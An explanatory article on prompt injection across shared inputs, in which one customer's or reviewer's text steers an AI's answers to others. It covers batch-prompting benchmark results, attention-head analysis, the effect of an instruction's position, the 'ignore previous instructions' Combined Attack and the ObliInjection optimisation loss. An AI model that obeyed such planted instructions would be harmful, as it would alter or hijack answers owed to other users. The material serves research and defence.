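# How Competing Instructions Interfere When an AI Agent Reads Many Parties' Text at Once

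## How text from several parties ends up in one input

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a likely continuation of it. Companies use these models to build chat assistants, which answer questions, and agents, which can also act, for example by searching the web, sending an email or booking a flight. The text that reaches the model may come from many people and organisations at once, even though the exchange often looks like a conversation between one person and one machine. A bot in a group chat reads everybody's messages, a shop's assistant may take several customers' questions together, and a model summarising product reviews reads text from many strangers. When one of these parties writes an instruction, the model may apply it to somebody else's request, because nothing in the model reliably ties an instruction to the person who wrote it.

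A *shared input* is a single model input that a program has assembled from several parties' text. A *segment* is the part that comes from one party or source. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) uses "segment" this way for the reviews, news articles and retrieved passages that a program joins end to end into one model input.

A phone retailer's assistant might handle customers' requests three at a time. Ana asks when her new phone will arrive. Ben asks for a copy of his receipt and tells the assistant to recommend his repair shop in its answers to the other two customers. Carla asks where she can get a cracked screen fixed. The retailer wants three separate answers, but whether it gets them depends on how its program combines the requests and how the model responds to the combined text.

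### From messages to one row of tokens

A model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks that software has turned into numbers. In OpenAI's (2025) guide to its gpt-oss models, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes the eight numbers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. Both 2s become 17. The model calculates one new token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the end, and repeats. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including both the input and the answer.

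A chat is also a row of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that a program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (such as "user") and content. A template then turns the list into a single row and adds control tokens that mark where each role begins and ends. If the program omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

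These markers began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that an early model given a simple sum might reply with another sum, because that was a plausible continuation of the text. Users got answers by typing labels for "user" and "assistant" into the prompt. Developers later replaced the typed labels with special tokens that only the program inserts, and gradually used them for more purposes, including marking which text the model should trust.

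OpenAI's format for gpt-oss has five roles, which take priority in this order when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The token that opens a message is number 200006 and the one that closes it is 200007, and both sit in the same sequence as the tokens for ordinary text. They have an effect because the model is trained to respond to them. Ye and colleagues have evidence that this effect is weaker than developers intend. They trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which role marker surrounds a piece of text. Then they wrapped real users' messages in the marker for tool output. Across four models, the classifier still rated the text as 76 to 88 percent "user", so the wording had more influence than the marker. This measures the models' internal activity, not their behaviour, but it is a good reason not to assume that role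 markers keep different parties' text separate.

None of the five roles separates Ana from Carla. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested interfaces that had no distinct roles for several end users, so they had to write everybody's text into one user message, with names or tags to show who wrote what. The retailer's program does the same. It puts the retailer's instructions in a system message, copies the requests from Ana, Ben and Carla into one user message, numbered one to three, and then opens the assistant's turn. Ben's order therefore sits under the same role marker as the two requests it is about. The numbers that separate the customers are ordinary characters that any customer could type.

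The row also grows while an agent works. To answer Ana, the model needs the courier's tracking data, so it writes a *tool call*, which consists of a function's name and the details to pass to it, followed by a token that makes the program stop the model and run the function. The program adds the result to the row as a new message and starts the model again on the whole row. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes this loop and notes that conventional software has separate channels for different kinds of input, while an agent keeps everything in a single context, with markers in between. By the time the assistant answers Ana, the row holds text from the retailer, three customers and a courier.

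### Four settings

Shared inputs arise in at least four settings, which differ in how long a segment of text persists and in what the model must produce.

The retailer's assistant is a case of *batch prompting*: putting several queries into one prompt and having the model answer all of them in one output. The purpose is to save money. Queries often need the same long preamble, such as a set of worked examples or a document, and a batch lets the model process it once. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, write the procedure as

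$$\text{Prefix} \,\|\, q_1 \,\|\, q_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, q_n \;\longrightarrow\; r_1 \,\|\, r_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, r_n$$

where the double bar means joining text end to end, each $q$ is a query and each $r$ is the answer with the same number. Ideally $r_3$ depends on the prefix and $q_3$ alone. But the model has all the queries in front of it while it writes $r_3$, and one malicious query can alter the answers to the rest.

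In a group chat, text arrives over time. *GroupGPT* (2026) defines the chat as an ordered sequence of utterances, each labeled with its speaker's identity. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents in shared workspaces, adds a role and a record of the agent's tool calls to each entry, and its agent reads the full transcript at every turn. If the retailer moved its three customers to a shared support channel, Ben could post his order on Monday and Carla could ask her question on Tuesday. Patlan and colleagues use the term "cross-user poisoning" for an instruction that stays in the transcript and later takes effect while the agent serves another user.

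An agent that reads a collection of documents or reviews usually produces one output, for a reader who wrote none of the segments. If Ana, Ben and Carla had reviewed a phone instead of asking for help, Ben's order would have a single target, the summary that the retailer shows to shoppers. In *ObliInjection*, Wang and colleagues treat the data in such cases as $n$ segments joined in some order. The attacker generally knows neither the order nor $n$, and the service provider may shuffle the segments on purpose. Their experiments use collections of 6 to 100 segments.

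An agent's list of tools is also a shared input. Each segment is a tool's name and description, often written by a different company, and the agent has to pick a tool for the task. These companies are rivals. If the agent books Carla's repair through Ben's tool, the shop next door loses the job. In OpenAI's format, tool definitions go in the developer message, which outranks the user, while a tool's results arrive in a tool message, which ranks lowest. A program that copies an outside company's description into the developer message therefore nominally ranks that company above the customer.

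### How segments share the model's attention

The part of the model that lets one segment affect the answer to another is *attention*. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a model around it, the transformer, as a way of relating words to each other however far apart they stand. For each position in the row the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To work out what to write next, it compares the query $q$ at the current position with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ so far. The comparison gives each position a weight:

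$$a_j = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The dot product $q \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key match well. Dividing it by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing too large. The *softmax* function then takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. The output is the average of the values $v_j$ under those weights. A mask gives later positions a weight of zero, so Ana's tokens, which come first, are unaffected by Ben's or Carla's. The answers come after all three requests and can draw on any of them directly.

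A segment's share is the sum of the weights of its tokens. The shares of all the segments, together with those of the retailer's instructions, the markers and the answer so far, must add up to one, so one share can grow only if others shrink. In a hypothetical example that ignores the markers and the answer so far, the exponentials add up to 2 for the retailer's instructions, 3 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 2 for Carla. The shares are then 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent. If Ben rewrites his request so that his total rises to 8, his share becomes 53 percent. Ana's share falls to 20 percent, and Carla's and the retailer's fall to 13 percent each, although their text hasn't changed. Making a segment longer has a similar effect, because every extra token adds a positive number to its total. The survey by Wang and colleagues uses the phrase "attention competition" for attacks that draw weight away from the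 system prompt in this way.

A segment's share of the attention weight does not measure how far the model obeys it. A weight determines how much of a token's value enters an average, but the value itself may carry any information, including signs that the sentence is a quotation or an attempted attack. A model has to process Ben's order to refuse it. There are also many sets of weights. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention calculations, or heads, side by side in each layer, stacked six layers in each half of their model, and put a further network after the attention step in every layer to transform the result. After the first layer, the numbers at a position in Carla's request already contain some information from earlier text, including Ben's order, so weight on Carla's tokens is no longer weight on her words alone. The formula explains why segments can affect one another, but researchers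 have to observe the model's behavior to find out which instruction it follows.

### Prompt injection and how researchers count it

*Prompt injection* is placing instructions in text a model reads so that it does what their author wants instead of its assigned task. In *ObliInjection*, Wang and colleagues give the idea a formal shape. Let $s$ be the instruction for the assigned task, $x^c$ the data after the attacker has tampered with it, $f$ the model and $r^e$ the response the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if

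$$f(s \,\|\, x^c) \simeq r^e$$

that is, if the response matches the attacker's or means the same thing.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of targeted answers, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Studies count success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Yue and Yao count queries, so an attack on a batch can partly succeed. If Ben's advertisement appears in Carla's answer but not in Ana's, he has succeeded with one of his two targets. In the review setting of *ObliInjection*, each attempt produces a single response, which either matches the one the attacker wanted or does not. Patlan and colleagues count tasks, and an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions while serving an innocent user. Booking Carla a repair at Ben's shop would count if Ben had specified that action.

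### Text that should only inform, and users who may instruct

Reviewers have no authority to instruct a model that reads their reviews, so the model should use the information in a review and follow no instructions in it. Models do not always keep to this rule. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, has such a rule. Operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users may give instructions, but Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them when it acts on the guidance of the operator and the user.

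That rule cannot help the retailer. Ben is a customer, and the assistant has to follow one of his two sentences to send him his receipt. If it ignored every instruction in the user message, it would serve nobody. The main distinction Patlan and colleagues draw is that defences against ordinary prompt injection separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, whereas several users of one agent all send instructions that look legitimate. The retailer needs to limit the scope of each customer's instructions, so that Ben can instruct the assistant about his own receipt but not about its answer to Carla. To enforce that limit, the system needs a record of who wrote each sentence and whose affairs it concerns, and a single user message with typed labels does not record either reliably.

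The difficulty does not depend on bad intentions. If Ben had asked for "all answers in Spanish", meaning only the answers to his own questions, Carla might have received Spanish as well. Users can also disagree openly. Yang and colleagues gave models requests from employees of different rank and measured how accurately the models carried out the right instructions, which in a conflict were the senior person's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94.2 percent when the requests were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4 to 82.0 percent, while GLM-5.3, which had the best average across the whole benchmark, lost only three points. These were synthetic office scenarios with an explicit order of authority. Ana, Ben and Carla have no such order, so a model cannot settle their conflicts by seniority.

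OpenAI attributes several safety failures, including prompt injection, to models following the wrong instruction, and trains models to rank instructions by how trusted their source is. This approach suits reviews and web pages, which should rank lowest. When several users have equal authority, ranking sources doesn't determine what each user's instructions should apply to.

### Three ways to interfere with a rival

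Ben could harm Carla's interests in three ways. He could change her answer by adding his advertisement to it. He could put his interests in place of hers, so that the assistant does his task instead, or picks his tool when it would have picked a competitor's. Or he could stop the assistant from processing her request, for example with a false notice that her request has already been handled, or with text that makes the model refuse the entire prompt. Carla might not notice an altered answer, and although she would probably notice a missing one, she would have no way of knowing that another customer had caused it.

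None of the studies named above tests all three together. Yue and Yao measure altered answers, and Patlan and colleagues measure actions on another user's behalf. Most experiments also have only one attacker, and the other parties are passive. Yue and Yao place one malicious query in each batch, and the attacker in *ObliInjection* controls one segment. Their success rates show how often Ben would succeed when Ana and Carla only ask their questions, but not what the assistant would do if Carla had also inserted an instruction about Ben.

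## How one query can change the answers to others in a batch

In batch prompting, the retailer wants each answer $r_i$ to depend only on the shared prefix and its own query $q_i$. In terms of probability, the model should draw the answer from

$$P(r_i \mid \text{Prefix},\, q_i)$$

In practice the answer depends on much more. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, give an expression that, with the prefix included, becomes

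$$P(r_i \mid \text{Prefix},\, q_1, \dots, q_n,\, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The model's context contains every query in the batch and every answer it has already written. Ben's request can therefore affect Carla's answer in two ways. The model can attend to his request directly while it writes to her, or it can copy the advertisement from Ana's answer earlier in the same output. Language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, so one altered answer probably makes the next more likely to be altered too.

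Queries in a batch influence one another even when nobody is attacking. Srivastava and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, on 13 benchmarks. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 15 cut the average reasoning per query from 2,950 tokens to 710 and raised average accuracy from 75.0 to 78.2 percent. The models sometimes worked out a pattern on earlier questions and applied it to later ones. Part of the accuracy gain arose because a model given a single question sometimes second-guessed itself until it ran out of tokens, which the researchers scored as a wrong answer. They filled each batch from a single benchmark, so the questions were similar and the influence mostly helped. The influence can do harm when one query contains an instruction about the others.

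### How BatchSafeBench works

Yue and Yao built a benchmark, BatchSafeBench, to measure how often such an instruction takes effect. It covers two situations in which queries share a long prefix. In the first, the prefix is a set of worked examples, and the queries are 200 maths word problems from the public dataset GSM8k. In the second, the prefix is paragraphs of text, and the queries are 200 reading-comprehension questions about them from the HotpotQA dataset. They grouped the queries into 80 batches of five, 40 from each dataset.

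The researchers had GPT-4o write a large number of attack instructions, removed similar ones by hand and kept 150. Fifty are *content attacks*, which add something before or after every answer, such as an advertisement or a phishing link. The other hundred are *reasoning attacks*, fifty for each dataset, which change how the model works out or states its answers. One for the maths problems might make the model square every result before reporting it, and one for the reading questions might make it double the first letter of every word.

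Each batch therefore has 100 instructions that apply to it, 50 of each type. Yue and Yao tested them one at a time, attaching each to a random question in the batch, which gave 8,000 test inputs across the 80 batches. Ben's instruction to recommend his repair shop would be a content attack. Telling the assistant to add a week to every delivery date would be a reasoning attack, and Ana would see nothing odd in her answer.

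The other four queries in each batch are ordinary questions from the datasets, so the results apply to an attacker among passive co-users.

The ASR here is the percentage of queries for which the malicious query $q_i$ changes the answer to another query, $r_j$ with $j \neq i$. GPT-4o judged whether an answer had changed by comparing the answers with and without the attack, using a separate evaluation question for each instruction. In a manual check of 100 batches, its judgments matched the human ones 98.5 percent of the time.

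One detail of the scoring doesn't fit the definition, because the judge has to report a total from 0 to 5 although only four of the five answers belong to other users. If the total includes the attacker's own answer, and that answer always complies, a reported ASR of 62.8 percent corresponds to 53.5 percent for the other users, and 92.5 percent corresponds to 90.6 percent. The models' ranking would stay the same.

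### Results by model

Every model followed the attacker's instruction in more than 60 percent of answers on average. Yue and Yao ran DeepSeek-R1 on only 100 of the 8,000 inputs because it was slow, so its figures are less certain than the rest. This table gives the ASR in percent:

| Model | GSM8k, content | GSM8k, reasoning | HotpotQA, content | HotpotQA, reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
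| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1 | 92.3 | 97.8 | 86.6 | 93.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.0 | 77.0 | 83.5 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.2 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 55.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 42.9 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 inputs) | 100.0 | 97.6 | 92.8 | 96.7 | 96.8 |

Yue and Yao also measured accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. For content attacks, they removed the added text before comparing an answer with the correct one.

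| Model | GSM8k, no attack | GSM8k, content | GSM8k, reasoning | HotpotQA, no attack | HotpotQA, content | HotpotQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 90.3 | 24.6 | 88.7 | 79.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | 88.7 | 22.7 | 77.8 | 72.5 | 51.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.2 | 95.1 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.2 | 86.4 | 25.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.4 | 72.3 | 20.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 41.2 |
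| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 80.1 | 27.1 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 inputs) | 96.0 | 95.5 | 15.5 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 58.8 |

Reasoning attacks did the most damage on the maths problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0 percent to 24.6 percent when the batch contained one malicious query. The model followed the malicious instruction 93.1 percent of the time, but accuracy did not fall further because some of these instructions only change the form of the reasoning, for example by requiring bullet points, and an answer that follows them can still be correct.

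A low ASR can also hide damage. Llama 3.2 3B followed the maths reasoning attacks in 64.0 percent of answers, and the judge counted the other 36.0 percent as unaffected. If the model had got its usual 78.4 percent of those remaining answers right, its overall accuracy would have been at least 28 percent, but it was 20.1 percent. Unless the remaining questions were mostly harder ones, the instruction must have caused some wrong answers even when the model didn't carry it out.

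Even content attacks lowered accuracy, by up to 13 percentage points on HotpotQA. Yue and Yao examined the outputs and found that the errors occurred when the attack put an unrelated phrase in front of an answer. The model then has to produce the answer as a continuation of that phrase, which may cause the error.

In this main test, neither the models nor the services Yue and Yao used to access them refused any attacked batch. When an attack failed, the model ignored the instruction without mentioning it. The retailer would therefore not learn of Ben's attempt, whether or not it worked.

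### Position, batch size and wording

For all six models that Yue and Yao ran in full, the malicious query worked best when it came first in the batch. It also tended to work better at the end than in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate differed by up to 27 percentage points between the beginning and the middle. Yue and Yao suggest that models are more sensitive to the beginning and end because training examples often put important instructions there, but they did not test this. A user normally cannot choose a place in the batch, but if the program orders queries at random, someone who sends many requests will be first in about a fifth of the batches of five.

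The attack works almost as well in larger batches. Yue and Yao regrouped the same questions into batches of ten and tested 4,000 inputs. GPT-4o's average attack success rate barely changed, at 91.9 percent, and Claude's stayed at about 69 percent. The two smallest models dropped by four to five points, to 59.4 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 58.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. One attacker in a batch of ten therefore alters about twice as many answers as in a batch of five.

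A larger batch also makes it more likely that an innocent user will share it with an attacker. If a fraction $p$ of all queries is malicious and the program fills batches at random, the chance that at least one of the other $n-1$ queries is malicious is

$$1 - (1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

If one query in a hundred is malicious, the chance that a given query shares its batch with at least one malicious query is 3.9 percent for a batch of five and 8.6 percent for a batch of ten. The benchmark tests only batches with a single attacker, so its attack success rates cannot be applied to the rare batches that contain two.

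Offensive wording made a much bigger difference. Yue and Yao rewrote the content attacks so that the model had to add a statement from a dataset of hate speech. GPT-4o's ASR fell from about 91 percent on the original content attacks to 30.9 percent, and Claude's fell from 71 to 10.1 percent. Most of the models refused the batch in some cases. DeepSeek-R1 still complied 95.1 percent of the time and never refused. Yue and Yao used it through Microsoft's Azure service and note that the service's content filter may not have been set up properly for it.

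The models had some resistance, but it depended on what the attacker wanted them to write. Many of the original instructions ask for something innocuous, such as an encouraging phrase or a summary at the end. Training against hate speech helps a model reject the offensive version, but it doesn't help the model reject a link to a repair shop or an extra calculation step that makes every result wrong.

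### Which attention heads carry the instruction

Yue and Yao suspected that particular attention heads bring the attacker's instruction into other users' answers. They tested this in one model, Llama 3.2 3B, using *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on two nearly identical inputs, copy an internal result from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, that internal result has a causal effect on the output.

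Their two inputs differed by a single word. In the attack version, a malicious query told the model to add some text at the end of "every" answer. In the harmless version, "this" replaced "every", so the instruction applied only to that query's own answer. The query with the instruction always came somewhere after the first. Both inputs ended with a finished answer to the first query, and the model had to write the next token. In the attack version, it normally began the attacker's text, starting with a token that Yue and Yao call $t_{org}$. In the harmless version, it went on to the second answer, starting with a token $t_{cnt}$.

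The researchers saved the output of every head from the harmless run. They then repeated the attack run many times, each time replacing the output of one head with the saved version, and calculated an *intervention effect*:

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(t_{cnt}) - P(t_{cnt})}{P(t_{cnt})} + \frac{P(t_{org}) - P^*(t_{org})}{P^*(t_{org})}\right]$$

Here $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ is the same probability after it. The first fraction grows as the model becomes more likely to move on to the second answer, and the second grows as it becomes less likely to write the attacker's text. A head scores zero if replacing it changes neither probability. To use invented numbers, if a replacement raises $t_{cnt}$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers $t_{org}$ from 0.8 to 0.5, the fractions are 2 and 0.6, and the score is 1.3.

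A few heads stood out, including head 3 in layer 12, head 19 in layer 15 and head 17 in layer 13. Replacing the output of any one of them shifted the model away from the attacker's text and towards the next answer, across different instructions and both datasets. These heads, which Yue and Yao named "interference heads", also directed most of their attention to the attack instruction. No earlier answer in these inputs contained the attacker's text for the model to copy, so the experiment concerns the direct route from the malicious query to somebody else's answer.

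The name suggests more than the experiment can establish, because the two inputs differ in how many answers the instruction covers, not in who wrote it. If the retailer itself asked for a polite closing line under every answer, the model might well use the same heads to comply, and disabling them would then remove a line the retailer wants. Yue and Yao raise a version of this problem when they say that a defence would have to separate the parts of the model that cause only interference from those it also needs for its tasks. Their evidence comes from five content attacks and 100 batches. They measured the probability of the next token while replacing one head at a time, and did not report whether the ASR falls when these heads are disabled.

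Later work on ordinary prompt injection gives two more reasons for caution. First, *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruction-following is spread over many heads and layers. Second, a head that attends to an attack may be helping the model flag it. The researchers trained an adjustment for each head that scales its attention to untrusted text. The adjustments reduced this attention in most heads but increased it in a minority. When the researchers kept only the increases in GPT-OSS-20B, the share of injected instructions that the model flagged rose from 11 to 28 percent. The attention pattern of the interference heads would therefore prove little by itself, but Yue and Yao also have causal evidence for them.

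Noticing an attack and obeying it also seem to be separate steps. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to act as a company's customer service agent while some users tried to make it abandon that role. In Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier could detect an attack from activity in early layers, but interventions before layer 19 had almost no effect on whether the model complied. Similarly, in BatchSafeBench, a classifier of this kind detected attacked batches with more than 90 percent accuracy in two models that obeyed most of the attacks.

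### Are models that follow instructions better more vulnerable?

Yue and Yao observed that more accurate models tended to have a higher attack success rate (ASR). They suggest that stronger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with the highest accuracy of the six models tested in full but an ASR well below GPT-4o's. Yue and Yao speculate that it has some safer way of filtering instructions.

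With only six models, one exception can change the correlation a lot. The correlation between average accuracy without an attack and average attack success rate is about 0.44 across all six, but about 0.86 when Claude is excluded. Accuracy on maths and reading questions is also only an indirect measure of the ability to follow instructions.

The developer's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) allows a more direct comparison of three of the models. It gives their scores on IF-Eval, which tests whether models obey instructions about the format of an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.5, GPT-4o 84.3 and DeepSeek-R1 83.3. Their ASRs in batches were 69.8, 92.5 and 96.8 percent respectively, so the models with higher IF-Eval scores had lower ASRs. The IF-Eval scores are too close together to establish that good instruction-following protects a model, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea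 that small differences in that ability explain large differences in ASR.

The suggestion has more support in comparisons of different-sized models from the same family. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested models on passages that contained an embedded instruction. Qwen3 models dropped their assigned task to follow one such instruction in 26 percent of cases at 1.7 billion parameters, 74 percent at 4 billion and 95 percent at 32 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and more of them usually make it more capable.) Yue and Yao's own results are less consistent. Llama 3 70B was more vulnerable than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about equal.

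Comparisons across many developers' models show no such rise. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. ASR here is the number of successful attacks divided by attempts. Its correlation with scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, so the more capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but their ASRs were 8.5 and 4.8 percent. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model, Opus, had the lowest ASR at 0.5 percent, compared with 1.0 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

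Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found a similar correlation, −0.28, between ASR and scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning across 19 models. Small models also did worst in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested 13 models on instructions injected into web pages. Small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2 percent of runs, compared with 1.2 percent for large models and 0.6 percent for closed-source ones. Low rates in that study do not necessarily show resistance, because some models produced no usable output and so could not carry out the attack either.

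These results are compatible if a planted instruction takes effect only when the model is able to carry it out and has not learned in training to resist it. Very small models often lack the ability, which would explain the steep rise with size in the Qwen3 family. Among more capable models, differences in training matter more, which would explain the otherwise puzzling result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On this view, Yue and Yao are partly right, since a better ability to follow instructions gives an attacker more to exploit, but that ability alone does not make the model obey.

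In the competition and the web pages, the instructions were in material that the model was supposed to treat as data, but in BatchSafeBench all five queries are legitimate requests, labelled with numbers but no names. A model could reasonably take them for one person's list of questions, in which case it would be correct to apply an instruction about "every answer" to all five. The model may do this simply because nothing tells it that the questions come from different people. Claude's behaviour supports this explanation. Its average ASR fell from 69.8 to 0.7 percent when Yue and Yao added a prompt telling it to treat each query as coming from a different user, so strong instruction-following helped the defender in that case.

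Yue and Yao tested models from 2024 and January 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of BatchSafeBench on models from 2026. The closest later work, *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), studies a different problem, in which a single user tries to get round the model's safety training rather than change anyone else's answers. It found that newer commercial models, including GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were less likely to refuse a harmful question when it shared a batch with harmless ones. The study doesn't estimate how often Ben would succeed with a current model, but it is evidence that the other queries in a batch still affect how such models respond.

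## How position, order and repetition decide which instruction is followed

Suppose a retailer's program combines 100 reviews of a phone and asks a model to summarize them. One reviewer, Ben, has hidden an instruction in his review. Whether the model follows it depends partly on where the program puts his review, which Ben can't see or control.

### Why a segment's place matters

The attention formula has no term for distance. A model gets each token's position separately and learns in training how to use it, so the design doesn't guarantee that it will follow the first or the last instruction. In most tests, models are more likely to follow the last one, perhaps because it is closest to where the model starts writing.

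Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a test environment in which an agent does office, banking, travel and chat tasks while reading text that may contain an attack. Attacks near the end of a tool's result worked best, with success rates of up to 70 percent against GPT-4o. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, put identical text at the start, middle or end of files, messages and web pages, and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. GPT-4o carried out the attack in 39.5 percent of runs with the text at the start, 40.1 percent with it in the middle and 51.2 percent with it at the end. The differences were much smaller for GPT-5.4, which carried out the attack in 12.6, 11.1 and 13.0 percent of runs, respectively, in coding tasks and 2.3, 3.3 and 5.7 percent in office tasks.

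The advantage was larger in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), where Li, Xiong and colleagues hid an instruction in research papers and had Gemini 3 Flash review them. Among papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, 67.1 percent rose to 8 or more with the instruction at the top, 48.1 percent with it in the middle and 87.3 percent with it at the bottom. Text that only distracts the model also does more damage late in the prompt. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy fell by an average of 60.4 percent with the distraction at the end and 48.7 percent with it at the start.

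Many attackers therefore write text meant to come at the end of the input. In the Combined Attack, a typical example that Wang and colleagues tested, the attacker writes that the assigned task is complete, tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and then states a new task. If nothing follows, the attacker's task is the obvious thing to do next. But if sixty more reviews follow, the model has good reason to carry on summarising, because the input has returned to the material that the retailer's instruction describes.

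Against seven open-weight models, the Combined Attack succeeded on average in 5.9 percent of cases with 100 reviews, 22.2 percent with 6 news articles and 26.9 percent with 10 retrieved passages. An attack that always worked in last position and never elsewhere would succeed in 1, 17 and 10 percent of cases. Position can't be the whole explanation, because individual models' success rates ranged from 0 to 87.5 percent.

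Two experiments changed what comes after the attack. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), moving the list of available tools from its usual place to just after the newest tool result lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 48 to 29 percent. Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the user's request after every tool result, which cut the success rate of their strongest attack from about 50 to 27.8 percent. They doubt this would stop an attacker who adapts, for instance by also telling the model to ignore future instructions.

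### Exceptions to the advantage of coming last

In BatchSafeBench, the malicious query worked best at the beginning of the batch, perhaps because the model could then copy the attacker's text from its first answer into every later one. This copying can't happen in a summary, which is a single answer.

Other exceptions depend on the model. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks that try to plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory. On one set of documents, Kimi-K2.6 with a defence against such attacks stored the attacker's entry in 53 percent of cases when the attack was near the end of the text, but in only 3 percent when it came after the end. Text added below the last line may be easier to recognise as foreign. The attack's position had only a modest effect on GPT-5.5.

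*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that when models rank search results, the size and direction of the effect of an instruction's position vary with the model family and the type of attack. Position mattered little when the model compared only two passages. The paper attributes this to the instruction having less surrounding text to compete with in a short input.

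The kind of document an instruction appears in can matter more than its position within that document. Guo and colleagues found that a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. People write instructions for developers in README files, so an agent has some reason to act on what it reads there. When an agent reads different kinds of document together, the party that writes the instruction-like one probably has an advantage.

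An attacker who could choose where to put an instruction would still have to guess which place is best. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick promising places in the tool-use tasks, attacks at its first choice succeeded 42 percent of the time. Attacks at the kind of place with the best past record succeeded 53 percent of the time.

### An attack that does not depend on order

Wang and colleagues designed *ObliInjection* for an attacker in Ben's position. He controls one segment and doesn't know the retailer's exact instruction or anything about the other reviews. He does know that the task is to summarise reviews, and he can look up the product. The main version of the attack also requires the model's parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

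The attacker starts with a response $r^e$ that he wants, such as a summary that calls the product useless. For one particular input, the *cross-entropy loss* measures how unlikely the model is to write it:

$$\ell = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P\left(r^e_j \mid s \,\|\, x^c \,\|\, r^e_{<j}\right)$$

As before, $s$ is the instruction and $x^c$ is the joined reviews. $r^e_j$ is the $j$-th of the response's $N$ tokens, and each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. The loss is lower when the response is more likely. If a response had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model would write all three with probability 0.36, and the loss would be 1.02.

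This loss applies to a single order of the reviews. The *order-oblivious loss* of a segment $x$ is the expected loss over random orders:

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\;\mathcal{X}' \subseteq \mathcal{X}_s,\;\, x^c \sim \text{Per}(\mathcal{X}' \cup \{x\})}\left[\,\ell\left(f(s_s \,\|\, x^c),\, r^e\right)\right]$$

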